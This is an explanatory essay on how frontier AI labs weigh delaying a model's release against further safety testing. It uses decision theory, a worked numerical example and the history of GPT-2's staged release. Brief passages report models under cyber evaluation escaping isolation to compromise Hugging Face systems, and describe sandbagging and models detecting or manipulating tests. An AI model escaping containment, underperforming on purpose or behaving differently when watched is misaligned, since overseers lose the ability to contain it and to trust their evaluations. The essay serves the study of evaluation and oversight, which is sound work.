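# The value of waiting for more evaluation before releasing a frontier AI model

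## What a lab decides when a model is finished

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models and are usually called labs. When a lab finishes training a model, it could offer the model to customers almost at once, but it knows the model's abilities and faults only in part. It can release the model, or keep it back for days, weeks or months while testing continues. A hold is a period in which a lab keeps a finished model from general release, which means making it available to any customer rather than only to staff or chosen partners.

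"Finished" here means that training is over. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The model first learns to predict very large amounts of text. Developers then shape it to follow instructions and decline some requests, a stage they call post-training. Much of the safety work comes after that. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes how it "red-teams" the resulting model, which means attacking it to find ways of making it misbehave, and then adds monitoring and enforcement around the product. If the attacks reveal a problem, the lab can train the model further, so a finished model may still change. Most labs also test earlier versions during training, so they already know something about the model when it is finished. They then have to decide how much more they want to know before releasing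 it.

Delaying a model's release to customers removes only some of the risk, because the lab usually keeps using or testing the model in the meantime. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Internal deployment, which is use by the lab's own staff and systems, can continue throughout the delay. Testing carries some danger too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident during the company's own cybersecurity evaluations, in which models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

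### The choices open to the lab

The most common form of general release is a hosted model, which runs on the lab's servers and which customers reach through an app or a programming interface. The lab can change or withdraw access later. It can also put safeguards between the customer and the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests and monitoring that picks out suspicious accounts. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra this way in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for that launch called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed and described strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions.

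In a limited release, the lab gives the model only to selected outside partners. This is often a step before general release. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to organisations in one of its access programmes and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A lab can also restrict only some of a model's abilities. OpenAI had announced that Astra's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities would stay with a small group of trusted testers even after the public had the rest.

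When a lab publishes open weights, it puts the model's parameters online, where anyone with suitable hardware can copy, run and retrain them. The lab cannot recall the copies or make anyone keep the safeguards.

The lab can also hold the model without releasing it outside the lab, or cancel it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. These options differ in how many people get the model, but how much the lab can reverse matters more for the timing of a release. The lab can end a hold at any time. It can restrict a hosted release later, but it cannot undo harm that users have already done with the model.

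### What the tests are for

A lab runs dangerous-capability tests to find out whether a model could help someone do severe harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into well-protected computers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body, covers several methods. The least demanding is to compare the model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the lab judged safe enough to release. A more demanding method is to test for one skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts think would-be attackers now need but lack. Testers can also simulate the attack by having novices work through a stand-in for its core steps, some with the model and some without, and comparing how often each group succeeds. Automated tests run fairly quickly but often miss part of what a model can do. Studies with human subjects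 take longer but give stronger evidence, which is one reason extra time can be worth having.

Labs test safeguards against misuse when a model has, or is suspected of having, a dangerous capability. Red-teamers try to get past the filters and the model's trained refusals, often with "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to trick a model into answering. Some labs set a numerical pass mark. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, quotes the one xAI adopted for hazardous biology and chemistry, which requires the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries.

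Alignment tests examine the model's own conduct, such as whether it deceives users or sabotages work without being asked to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes plans to systematically assess how Claude models tend to behave, and to attack the company's own auditing methods to learn whether they would catch a problem. Standards in this area are loose. xAI's criterion for release, as quoted by METR, was a dishonesty rate below 50% on the MASK benchmark.

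Outside testers may try methods that a lab's staff did not think of, and they have less stake in the launch date. When OpenAI first suspected that Astra had dangerous cyber abilities, it committed to having government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model. What outside testers can find depends on the access and time that the lab gives them.

### Why a pass is not proof

If testers spend a week trying to get a model to break into a hardened server and it fails every time, the model may be unable to do it, or the testers may not have found the way to bring the ability out. No number of failures can rule out the second possibility, though a single success would have shown that the model can break in.

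A model can fail a test even when it has the ability being tested. It may refuse the task because of its safety training, or underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The testers' elicitation may also be weak, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (a further, smaller round of training) and computing time they use to bring out what a model can do. Users who have months to experiment may do this better, which creates an elicitation gap between the test result and what the model later turns out to be capable of. For this reason OpenAI, in a passage that METR reproduces, treats any one-time attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use.

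Safeguard and alignment tests have similar problems. A safeguard that withstood every known jailbreak may fail against one that someone invents a month after release. In alignment tests, a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic cites AI systems' growing ability to detect and manipulate testing as one reason it cannot guarantee its own safety criteria.

As models improve, it also becomes harder to rule out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. More testing can considerably change a lab's estimate of the risk, but it seldom establishes that a model is safe.

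### How a test result becomes a decision

Most large labs have published safety frameworks, which state in advance what test results require safeguards or bar release. The first appeared in September 2023, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve companies that had one. All twelve frameworks included safeguards for deployment, and nine set out conditions under which the company would stop a deployment. Anthropic, Google and Meta have since replaced the versions that METR compared.

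Most frameworks have an if-then form, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) breaks into two thresholds. The first is a level of capability that could enable extreme harm without safeguards. If a model crosses it, the lab applies safeguards and then assesses the second threshold, whether the model is safe enough to deploy with them. A bad result on a capability test therefore raises the standard that the safeguards have to meet, but does not normally bar release.

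OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bars the release of a model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous field until OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the risk. At the next level, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision.

On 7 August 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI tightened security and expanded the testing of its safeguards because of that doubt alone. After more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, concluded that the model did meet the threshold because, with the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how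 to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released Astra two days later.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves more to judgement. Staff first assess what the model could do without protections. If it reaches a critical level, they add safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and decide whether it is acceptable. The estimate draws on a "safety case", which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes as a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Google also considers what rival models already offer, reasoning that one more model adds little risk if similar ones are available with few protections. It may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers, so they can get the model before testing is complete.

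Anthropic began with the firmest promise and has since loosened it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that general commitment with published risk reports, in which it explains whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide. The company still promises to delay in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

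These documents were voluntary at first, but the law now backs some of them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to put a model on the market only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices align with both. The labs still write most of the details and can change them. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own framework. A threshold, however well drawn, specifies what must happen once testers find a capability, but it gives much less guidance on how long they should keep looking for one they have not found.

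### Who gains and who loses from delay

The most obvious loss to users is the use of the model, and for some of them it is serious. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its restrictions would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to close security holes. The company has argued elsewhere that defenders now have a brief advantage over attackers. If that is right, weeks of delay matter to defenders.

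Each week that a lab holds back a finished model, it loses revenue and perhaps its place in the market, and the public goes without the model's benefits. Together, these losses make up the delay cost. Other precautions also cost money. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing it covered, and that the company had paused about two weeks of training aimed at deployment. But a lab that finds a flaw before launch avoids a public failure and possibly a lawsuit.

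When a lab delays a release, its rivals can win its customers. Whether the public benefits from the delay depends on how careful those rivals are. Anthropic gives this as its reason for no longer promising to pause regardless of what others do.

Waiting also helps the possible victims of misuse if the lab uses the time to find a danger or build a better safeguard, though most of them will never know it. These victims range from a hospital whose records an attacker encrypts to people infected by an engineered disease. The same hospital may also be a user waiting for a model that could find the holes in its software before an attacker does.

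Of these parties, only the lab ordinarily decides when to release a model. It bears all of its own lost revenue during a hold, while much of the harm from a premature release would fall on people outside the lab, so there is reason to expect holds that are too short. But the lab also captures only part of the model's benefit to users, which gives it less reason to release early. After each week of a hold, the lab has some new results and must decide again whether another week of testing is worth the delay.

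## When waiting pays: the theory and a worked example

Economists and statisticians worked out how to make this kind of choice decades before frontier models existed, using two ideas. The value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect a choice to turn out if they see a test result first. The option value of waiting is what someone gains by delaying an irreversible step until they know more. These are different, though people often confuse them. A lab can have a valuable test available and still be right to release the model without running it, because the test takes time.

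### What a test result is worth

In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard calculated how much information would be worth to a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company is unsure of its own costs and does not know what its rivals will bid. Without more information, it picks the bid with the highest average profit, given that a lower bid is more likely to win but leaves a thinner margin. If it learned the lowest rival bid, it could bid just below that figure when doing so would cover its expected costs, and otherwise stay out. Howard calculated the average profit with and without this information, before anyone knows what the lowest rival bid will be. The difference is the most the company should pay for the information.

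The same recipe works for any single decision. For each possible result, find the best action and its expected payoff. Average those payoffs, weighting each result by its probability. Then subtract the expected payoff of the best action without the result:

value of information = average payoff of the best choice after each result − payoff of the best choice with no result

The recipe assumes that the decision-maker can put probabilities and payoffs on the outcomes and will act on the test result. Under similar assumptions, the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has a negative expected value, and that its expected value is positive whenever it might affect the decision.

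A test whose result could not change the decision is worth nothing, however accurate or expensive it is. If a lab would keep to its announced launch date whatever its red-teamers reported, the last two weeks of red-teaming have no value for the release decision. The same is true if the lab has already decided to shelve the model. The testing may help with another decision, such as which filters to switch on, but then that decision has to justify it. Before a lab extends a hold, it should be able to name a result that would make it act differently, and that result has to be likely enough to justify the delay.

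### Steps that cannot be taken back

Howard's company has to bid by a deadline, but a lab can usually choose when to release a model, so it also needs a theory of timing. Environmental economists developed an early one. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) began by criticizing studies of pollution damage for treating a matter of probability as certain.

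Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later restated the argument in a few lines. A planner can permanently develop a piece of wild land now, or preserve it and decide again in the next period. The planner does not yet know what the land will be worth in each use, but will find out before then. A planner who preserves the land and expects to learn can pick whichever use turns out to be worth more, while one who works only with averages picks the use with the higher average value. The land's average value is at least as high under the first approach as under the second, and the difference is the quasi-option value of preservation. The proof does not require the planner to dislike risk.

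Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a closely related result while studying a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He found that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will take irreversible steps more often than they should, even if they are risk-neutral.

The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives three conditions for waiting to have value: irreversibility, uncertainty and an opportunity to learn more. If a lab would learn nothing new during a hold, the hold delays the release for no benefit.

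The value of waiting also depends on where the learning comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whether or not the development goes ahead. This assumption holds for much of a lab's own testing, but not for faults that appear only when a very large number of people use a model in ways that no tester thought of. A lab learns little about those faults by waiting, because it has to release the model to find them. A limited release can provide some of that information while keeping most of the decision open.

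### The factory that should wait

Economists who study business investment developed a similar theory, called "real options", which treats the chance to invest as an option, like the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The standard account is Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Its best-known example had already appeared in Pindyck (1990), *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*.

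A firm can build a widget factory for $800, which it cannot recover after building. The factory makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent.

If the firm builds now, its expected revenue is worth $1,100 in today's money, which leaves a profit of $300. That meets the usual business-school rule, which is to invest when the expected return exceeds the cost. Waiting a year and building only if the price goes up is worth more, $386 today, even though the firm loses the first year's sale and half the time builds nothing. The firm should therefore wait, and the freedom to decide next year is worth the $86 difference. The 1994 book doubles the dollar figures, so the same freedom is worth about $173 there.

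Pindyck calculates that the firm should build at once, rather than wait, if the factory costs less than $642 or if the chance of a price rise is above 88 per cent. The firm should also build now if its only choice is now or never, because it would then have no option to preserve.

For a project whose value fluctuates continuously, Pindyck gives a more general rule, which Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel had derived in 1986. The firm should invest only when the project's value exceeds its cost by a margin. The margin grows with the volatility of the project's value and shrinks as waiting forgoes more of that value. If the interest rate is 4 per cent, the project's value typically moves by 20 per cent a year, and waiting forgoes 4 per cent of that value a year, the project must be worth twice its cost before the firm invests. If waiting forgoes 8 per cent a year, about 1.4 times is enough.

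That margin does not apply to an AI model. The formula assumes that everyone can observe the value today, that it changes at random from then on, and that the option never expires. A finished model is either hazardous or not, and the lab learns which by testing it. The two-period factory example is a better guide because it also involves a single fact that is hidden now and known later.

### Why only bad news counts

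Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, asked what kind of news makes waiting worthwhile. Bernanke (1983), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, describes the timing of an irreversible investment as a trade-off between the extra returns from committing early and the information gained by waiting. A working paper with the same title, Bernanke (1980), contains a proof and a rule that needs almost no mathematics. An investor should commit now only if

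cost of delay > chance that the commitment will prove to be a mistake × expected size of the mistake

Pindyck's factory fits the rule. Waiting a year costs the firm $100 of revenue but saves it about $73 by delaying the $800 payment, so the net cost of delay is about $27. If the firm builds now, there is an even chance that the price will fall and it will have paid $800 for a factory worth $550. Avoiding that mistake is worth about $114 today, which exceeds the net cost of delay by the same $86.

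The possible price rise does not appear in this sum. If the higher price were $200 instead of $150, building now would be worth $550 and waiting $636, and the gap would still be $86. If the lower price were $25 instead of $50, the gap would widen to $211. The gap depends on how far the price might fall but not on how far it might rise, which is known as the "bad news principle". Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains why good news has no effect. A firm that invests now and a firm that waits for good news both collect the profits that follow it, so the two plans differ only in what happens before then, and those later profits give no reason to prefer either one.

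For a lab that would otherwise release its model, the principle means that the value of more testing comes from the results that would stop the launch. Extra weeks of testing might show that the model is even better at chemistry homework than its makers believed, but that possibility is no reason to delay release. The severity of the problems testers might find matters a great deal.

### An invented release decision

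The following example applies these ideas to a frontier model. Every number is invented, and no lab has published figures like these. Amounts are in billions of dollars and cover everyone affected, including people who never use the model.

A lab has finished a model and believes there is a 5 per cent chance that it is hazardous (p = 0.05). Releasing a safe model brings a gain of 10 (B = 10), releasing a hazardous one brings a loss of 100 (L = 100), and never releasing the model brings 0. The expected value of releasing now is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. This is greater than 0, so a lab that had to choose between releasing now and never releasing should release.

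The lab could instead spend eight weeks on a test that flags 80 per cent of hazardous models (sensitivity, s = 0.8) and 10 per cent of safe ones (false-alarm rate, f = 0.1). Out of a thousand models like this one, 950 would be safe and 50 hazardous. The test would pass 855 of the safe models and flag 95. It would flag 40 of the hazardous models and miss 10. If the lab releases the models that pass and shelves the rest, the average result is 0.855 × 10 − 0.010 × 100 = 7.55.

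The test therefore adds 3.05, before the cost of delay. There is a quicker way to the same figure. The test changes what happens only when it flags a model. With probability ps it flags a hazardous one, and the lab avoids a loss of L. With probability (1 − p)f it flags a safe one, and the lab gives up a gain of B. So

value of the test = psL − (1 − p)fB = 4.00 − 0.95 = 3.05

Waiting pays here only because a flag would change the lab's decision. With these payoffs, releasing is worthwhile as long as the chance of a hazard is below B/(B + L), or about 9 per cent. A pass lowers that chance from 5 per cent to 1.2 per cent, while a flag raises it to about 30 per cent, well above the threshold. If the chance had started at 1 per cent, a flag would have raised it only to 7.5 per cent. Releasing the model would still have been worthwhile, so the same test would have had no value.

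Suppose each week of delay loses the lab and its users 0.25. That would be the loss if the gain of 10 came in evenly over 40 weeks, after which a newer model made this one obsolete. An eight-week delay then loses 2.0, so testing first is worth 5.55 and releasing at once is worth 4.5. Testing first is better by about 1.05. Before subtracting the loss from delay, its advantage is 3.05, so a test with the same accuracy would be worth waiting for only if it took less than about 12 weeks (3.05 ÷ 0.25). Even a perfect test, which caught every hazardous model and never raised a false alarm, would have an advantage of only 5.0 before that loss, so on these numbers no test could justify a hold of more than 20 weeks.

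The quasi-option value of environmental economics differs from Dixit and Pindyck's option value. Traeger (2013) showed this in *What's the Option?*, following earlier work by Mensink and Requate, after Fisher had argued that the two were the same. Quasi-option value is what learning adds for someone who has already decided to wait. In the example it is 3.05, the gap between waiting eight weeks with the test and without it. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is what waiting and learning add over the best choice available without them. In the example it is 1.05, after the delay cost. Traeger points out that a positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify waiting. If the delay cost were 0.5 a week, the test would still be worth 3.05 to a lab that waited, but the delay cost would total 4.0, so the lab should release.

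The example overstates the value of testing if testers often miss what a model can do, because the sensitivity would then be below 0.8, or if the lab could withdraw a hazardous model quickly, because the loss would then be smaller. It understates the value of testing by assuming that the lab discards every model the test flags. A real lab would usually investigate, add safeguards and release the model later. If a false alarm delayed release by four more weeks instead of eliminating the whole gain of 10, the 0.95 in the formula would fall to about 0.1.

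### How long to keep testing

A lab does not usually choose between no test and one test of fixed length. It can stop after any week, and the later weeks tend to reveal less because testers try the most promising attacks early. Suppose that after t weeks the sensitivity is

s(t) = 0.9(1 − e^(−t/4))

It rises quickly at first and then levels off below 0.9, because even unlimited testing of this kind would miss some hazards. With the false-alarm rate still at 0.1 and the delay cost at 0.25 a week, the results are as follows.

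| Weeks of testing | Sensitivity | Value of the test | Delay cost | Net gain over releasing now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 1.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 2.55 | 1.50 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 2.94 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 0.86 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 0.33 |

The lab should stop evaluating when the value of another week falls to the weekly delay cost, which is 0.25 here. The sixth week raises the chance of catching a hazard by enough to be worth 0.285, but the seventh is worth only 0.222. In general, the lab should continue while pL × s′(t) is greater than the weekly delay cost, where s′(t) is the rate at which sensitivity is rising. In this example, the two are equal at t = 4 ln(4.5), or almost exactly six weeks.

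Twelve weeks is the longest the lab should be willing to wait for a test with a sensitivity of 0.8 if the alternative is no test at all, but if it can stop at any time, it should stop at six weeks. A lab that keeps waiting because the hold is still better than having released on day one will therefore hold for too long. What it has already lost by waiting is the same whether it releases now or continues, so it should base the decision only on what another week would bring.

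Holding the model for five or seven weeks instead of the best length, six, would leave the lab only about 0.03 worse off. But on these numbers, one week of extra testing is worse than none. The test is then worth only 0.045, because false alarms cancel most of the benefit of what it catches, while a week's delay loses the lab 0.25.

The calculation assumes that the lab fixes the length of the hold beforehand, but in practice the lab learns as it goes. A serious finding in the second week would end the exercise, while a result that nobody can explain would be a good reason to extend it, because it suggests that the remaining tests would reveal more than the curve predicts.

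### When the chance and the size of harm are guesses

The weakest inputs are p, the chance that the next frontier model will contribute to a catastrophe, and L, the damage if it does. No one has a record of past models from which to estimate p, and estimates of L could differ by a factor of a thousand. The value of the eight-week test, before subtracting the cost of delay, depends heavily on both.

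| Chance of a hazardous model | L = 50 | L = 100 | L = 200 | L = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 3.01 |
| 2% | 0 | 0.62 | 2.22 | 6.82 |
| 5% | 1.05 | 3.05 | 6.55 | 3.55 |
| 10% | 3.10 | 6.10 | 4.10 | 0 |

Eight weeks of delay cost 2.0, so the test is worth running wherever the figure is above that. The figure is zero where the result cannot change the lab's decision. In the top left, the chance and the harm are both so small that the lab would release the model even if the test flagged it. In the bottom right, where there is a 10 per cent chance of losing 500, the lab would keep the model back even after a pass, because the test misses one hazardous model in five. The test is most valuable in between, where the lab is close to undecided.

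The table also shows where the bad news principle stops applying. With a 5 per cent chance of losing 200, releasing now has a slightly negative expected value, so the lab would hold the model by default. The test's value then comes from the chance of good news, which would let the lab release.

A critic could fairly object that these numbers are guesses and that the arithmetic makes them look more rigorous than they are. A lab that wants to launch can choose a p of 1 per cent and conclude that further testing is worthless, while its opponents can choose 5 per cent and conclude the reverse, and neither can prove the other wrong. A graduate student in operations research raised a related problem in a comment on *Value of Information*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Decision analysis tends to assume that the analyst's model of the world is complete and unbiased, and it is hard to predict what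 research will find before it begins. The student thought the concept of value of information was useful mostly for deciding when to stop gathering it.

The objection is right about the inputs, but a lab that refuses to guess them and releases without the test is still acting as if p and L were low enough to justify doing so. Staff can also run the calculation backwards. If the loss from a hazardous release is 100, the eight-week test is worth running as long as p is above 3.7 per cent. Staff then only need to decide whether they would defend the claim that p is below 3.7 per cent, and an outside reviewer can ask them why.

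Sometimes that settles the matter. If everyone involved puts the chance at 10 per cent or more, or agrees that it is far below 1 per cent, they don't need to agree on a more precise figure. But often honest people could put p at 2 per cent or at 5, and with L at 100 those two estimates give opposite answers. The arithmetic then doesn't settle whether to hold, but a lab can use it to see which disagreement matters and which inputs it could improve. The lab can estimate the delay cost from its own sales forecasts. It can measure sensitivity and false alarms, at least roughly, by running its tests on models it has deliberately made dangerous and on others it knows to be harmless. The size of the worst harm is the hardest input to estimate. For misuse of biology in particular, the average loss may depend almost entirely on very rare and very large disasters, which no forecast of ordinary damage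 would pick up.

### Delay cannot be undone either

Defenders of early release can argue that waiting is also irreversible. A week in which a useful model sits unused cannot be recovered. If an attacker strikes a hospital that the model could have protected, releasing the model later will not restore the hospital's records. On this view, the theory gives no special preference to waiting.

The premise is true, and the theory already accounts for it. Bernanke's rule weighs the cost of delay against the expected mistake. In Pindyck's model, the option to wait loses value as waiting becomes more expensive, until the only choice is to invest now or never and the ordinary investment rule applies. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues more generally that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that delay often reduces an action's total benefit and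 can mean missing a key window.

The two losses build up differently, which favours waiting. The loss from a hold grows a little each week, and after six weeks the lab still has the choice it started with and knows more. After a hazardous release, much of the harm may arrive before anyone understands what has gone wrong. This is a reason to consider waiting, but not a sufficient one. In the worked example, the eight-week test stops being worthwhile once the delay cost passes about 0.38 a week, only 50% above the assumed figure.

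Assuming that every week of delay causes the same loss can also mislead. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw that the model could help to fix, or a rival is about to launch something similar, most of the loss from an eight-week hold may fall within a few days. A lab in that position should compare the value of testing with the loss from missing those days, not with an average weekly loss. It may be able to avoid most of the loss by giving early access to the users who would lose most from waiting, while it continues testing before releasing the model to everyone else.

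### A model of how AI firms time their releases

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) also applies real-options theory directly to AI releases. It tries to explain a pattern that AI companies seem to share, with long quiet periods, bursts of small updates and, less often, a new base model or architecture. In the model, a firm privately observes a randomly drifting measure of its technical standing and reputation. It can pay a small fixed cost for a "patch", which is easy to reverse, or a larger one for a "pivot", which is harder to reverse. Because every intervention has a fixed cost, the firm does best to wait while the measure stays within a certain band, patch when it falls to the bottom of the band and pivot when it reaches the top. This produces the sequence of waiting, patching, waiting and pivoting.

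The firm also chooses how often to publish results about performance and safety. Buhai studies equilibria in which the firm announces short pauses in publication around its decision points and just before buyers are ready to adopt the product. Just before adoption, a bad result could drive buyers away, while a good one would bring them in only slightly sooner. The model therefore predicts that firms will publish fewer results before a major release and many more when it arrives. It also predicts that a firm's debts will have little effect on when it patches, and that any distortion will be in when it pivots.

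The firm Buhai describes already knows its own condition and is choosing when to act on it, not waiting for safety tests. The lab in the worked example holds its model because it does not know whether the model is hazardous. If Buhai is right about the timing, a quiet month before a launch is weak evidence that a lab spent the month looking for dangers.

The model also leaves out harm to third parties. Its payoffs go to the firm, the buyer and the firm's lenders, and published safety signals matter because they affect the firm's reputation and therefore its sales. In the worked example, a lab that counted only a tenth of the possible harm would use an L of 10 instead of 100. The value of the test would then be 0.40 − 0.95 = −0.55, so the lab would do better to ignore the result and release even after a flag. This remains true if the lab also captures only half of the benefit.

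## GPT-2, GPT-4 and early Claude models: the first holds

Labs held back finished models years before any of them had a safety framework. OpenAI did so with GPT-2 in 2019. In 2022, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model for months without a published rule for which result would end the hold. Anthropic had such a rule when it delayed another model for about a week in February 2025.

### GPT-2: four releases in nine months

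GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019, was weak by later standards. It could write about a page of coherent prose, but a good sample usually took a few attempts, and it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse, spam and phishing. Clark (2024), one of the staff involved, recalls in *Import AI 375* that OpenAI was also thinking about the larger models that would follow. The company withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model and released a much smaller one. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

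| Release in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Much less capable than the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Little sign of misuse, and many useful applications |
| November | 1.5 billion | Only slightly more convincing than the August version |

Each version of GPT-2 was an open-weights release, so staging divided one irreversible step into four smaller ones, with time to learn between them. OpenAI could not learn from private testing, for example, whether spammers would bother with a text generator. Releasing the smallest version gave it some evidence at a fraction of the possible harm, and it could still decide whether to release the others. Hanemann noted that Arrow and Fisher had left out this kind of learning.

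The method depends on the small model resembling the large one. If a model needs 1.5 billion parameters to write useful propaganda, a summer without observed misuse of the 355-million-parameter version is no evidence about the full model. OpenAI partly addressed this by letting four universities and institutes study the larger versions under agreement. The lab also has to keep what it hasn't yet released from leaking. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Stability AI first offered it as a hosted model in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later, before the company had published them.

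In August OpenAI said that a finding from one of its partners, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still stop the final release. The remaining study therefore had some value for the decision, at least in principle.

### What the studies found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text. In their early experiments, the model continued the opening of a real *New York Times* article, and a person chose the better attempts. 72 per cent of one group of readers judged these articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real ones. In its announcement releasing the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

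In a second study, readers rated the credibility of outputs that had not been hand-picked. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. But the increase looks small partly because OpenAI was comparing the full model with a version it had already released. A lab that compares each model only with the previous release can end up releasing one it would have withheld at the start.

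The other findings were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained copies of GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and found that each could then produce consistent propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's output about 95 per cent of the time, but the company had estimated that a working system would need to reach at least 99.9 per cent. A platform that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of genuine posts would flag 50,000 in every million. Detection also became harder as the models grew. An earlier, simpler detector was 88 per cent accurate on the smallest version and 74 per cent accurate on the largest, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

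OpenAI released the full model anyway, largely because it found nobody misusing the smaller ones. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff watched forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found talk of misuse but no working code, and the people talking showed little technical skill. The report attributes the talk, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of OpenAI's own announcement. This is fairly good evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about governments and sophisticated criminals, who were best placed to do harm and whom the staff could not observe.

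Replication also weakened the case for waiting. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and by November other organisations had released larger models. OpenAI kept to its schedule partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release, so some of the last three months' delay was not for learning more about the model.

The partners depended on OpenAI for access, which could discourage criticism. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who sees a model early, so that auditors could share unflattering results without fear of losing access.

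### Whether the caution was worth it

Many AI researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some called the hold a publicity stunt. Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, argued more carefully that society has to restrict destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once people know about them. Zhang's example was photo editing, which helped Stalin rewrite history because few people knew that photographs could be faked, whereas Photoshop did little harm because the public knew. Zhang added that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for direct misuse, and that secrecy would damage a research culture built on sharing.

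Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI committed to a release date. That would give the public time to prepare, but a fixed date means no later finding can change the decision to release. A fixed date is more suitable for a lab that already knows what the danger is and needs time to warn people than for one still trying to find out.

OpenAI had no language model on sale in 2019, so the delay cost it little or no revenue. Researchers waited nine months for the full model, and OpenAI lost goodwill. Clark suspects that the hold also provoked people to build and publish copies to prove OpenAI wrong. Five years later, Clark judged that everything on OpenAI's list of misuses had happened, but mostly with much better systems, much later and with less effect than the staff had expected. The most disruptive use so far, low-grade text mass-produced for money, was not on the list. Clark also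 faults the team for running too few experiments. It had a study of fake news, for instance, but none of impersonation.

Later use of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, exposed the same weakness in the forecasts. OpenAI staff had concentrated on political disinformation, but *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for purposes that included promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

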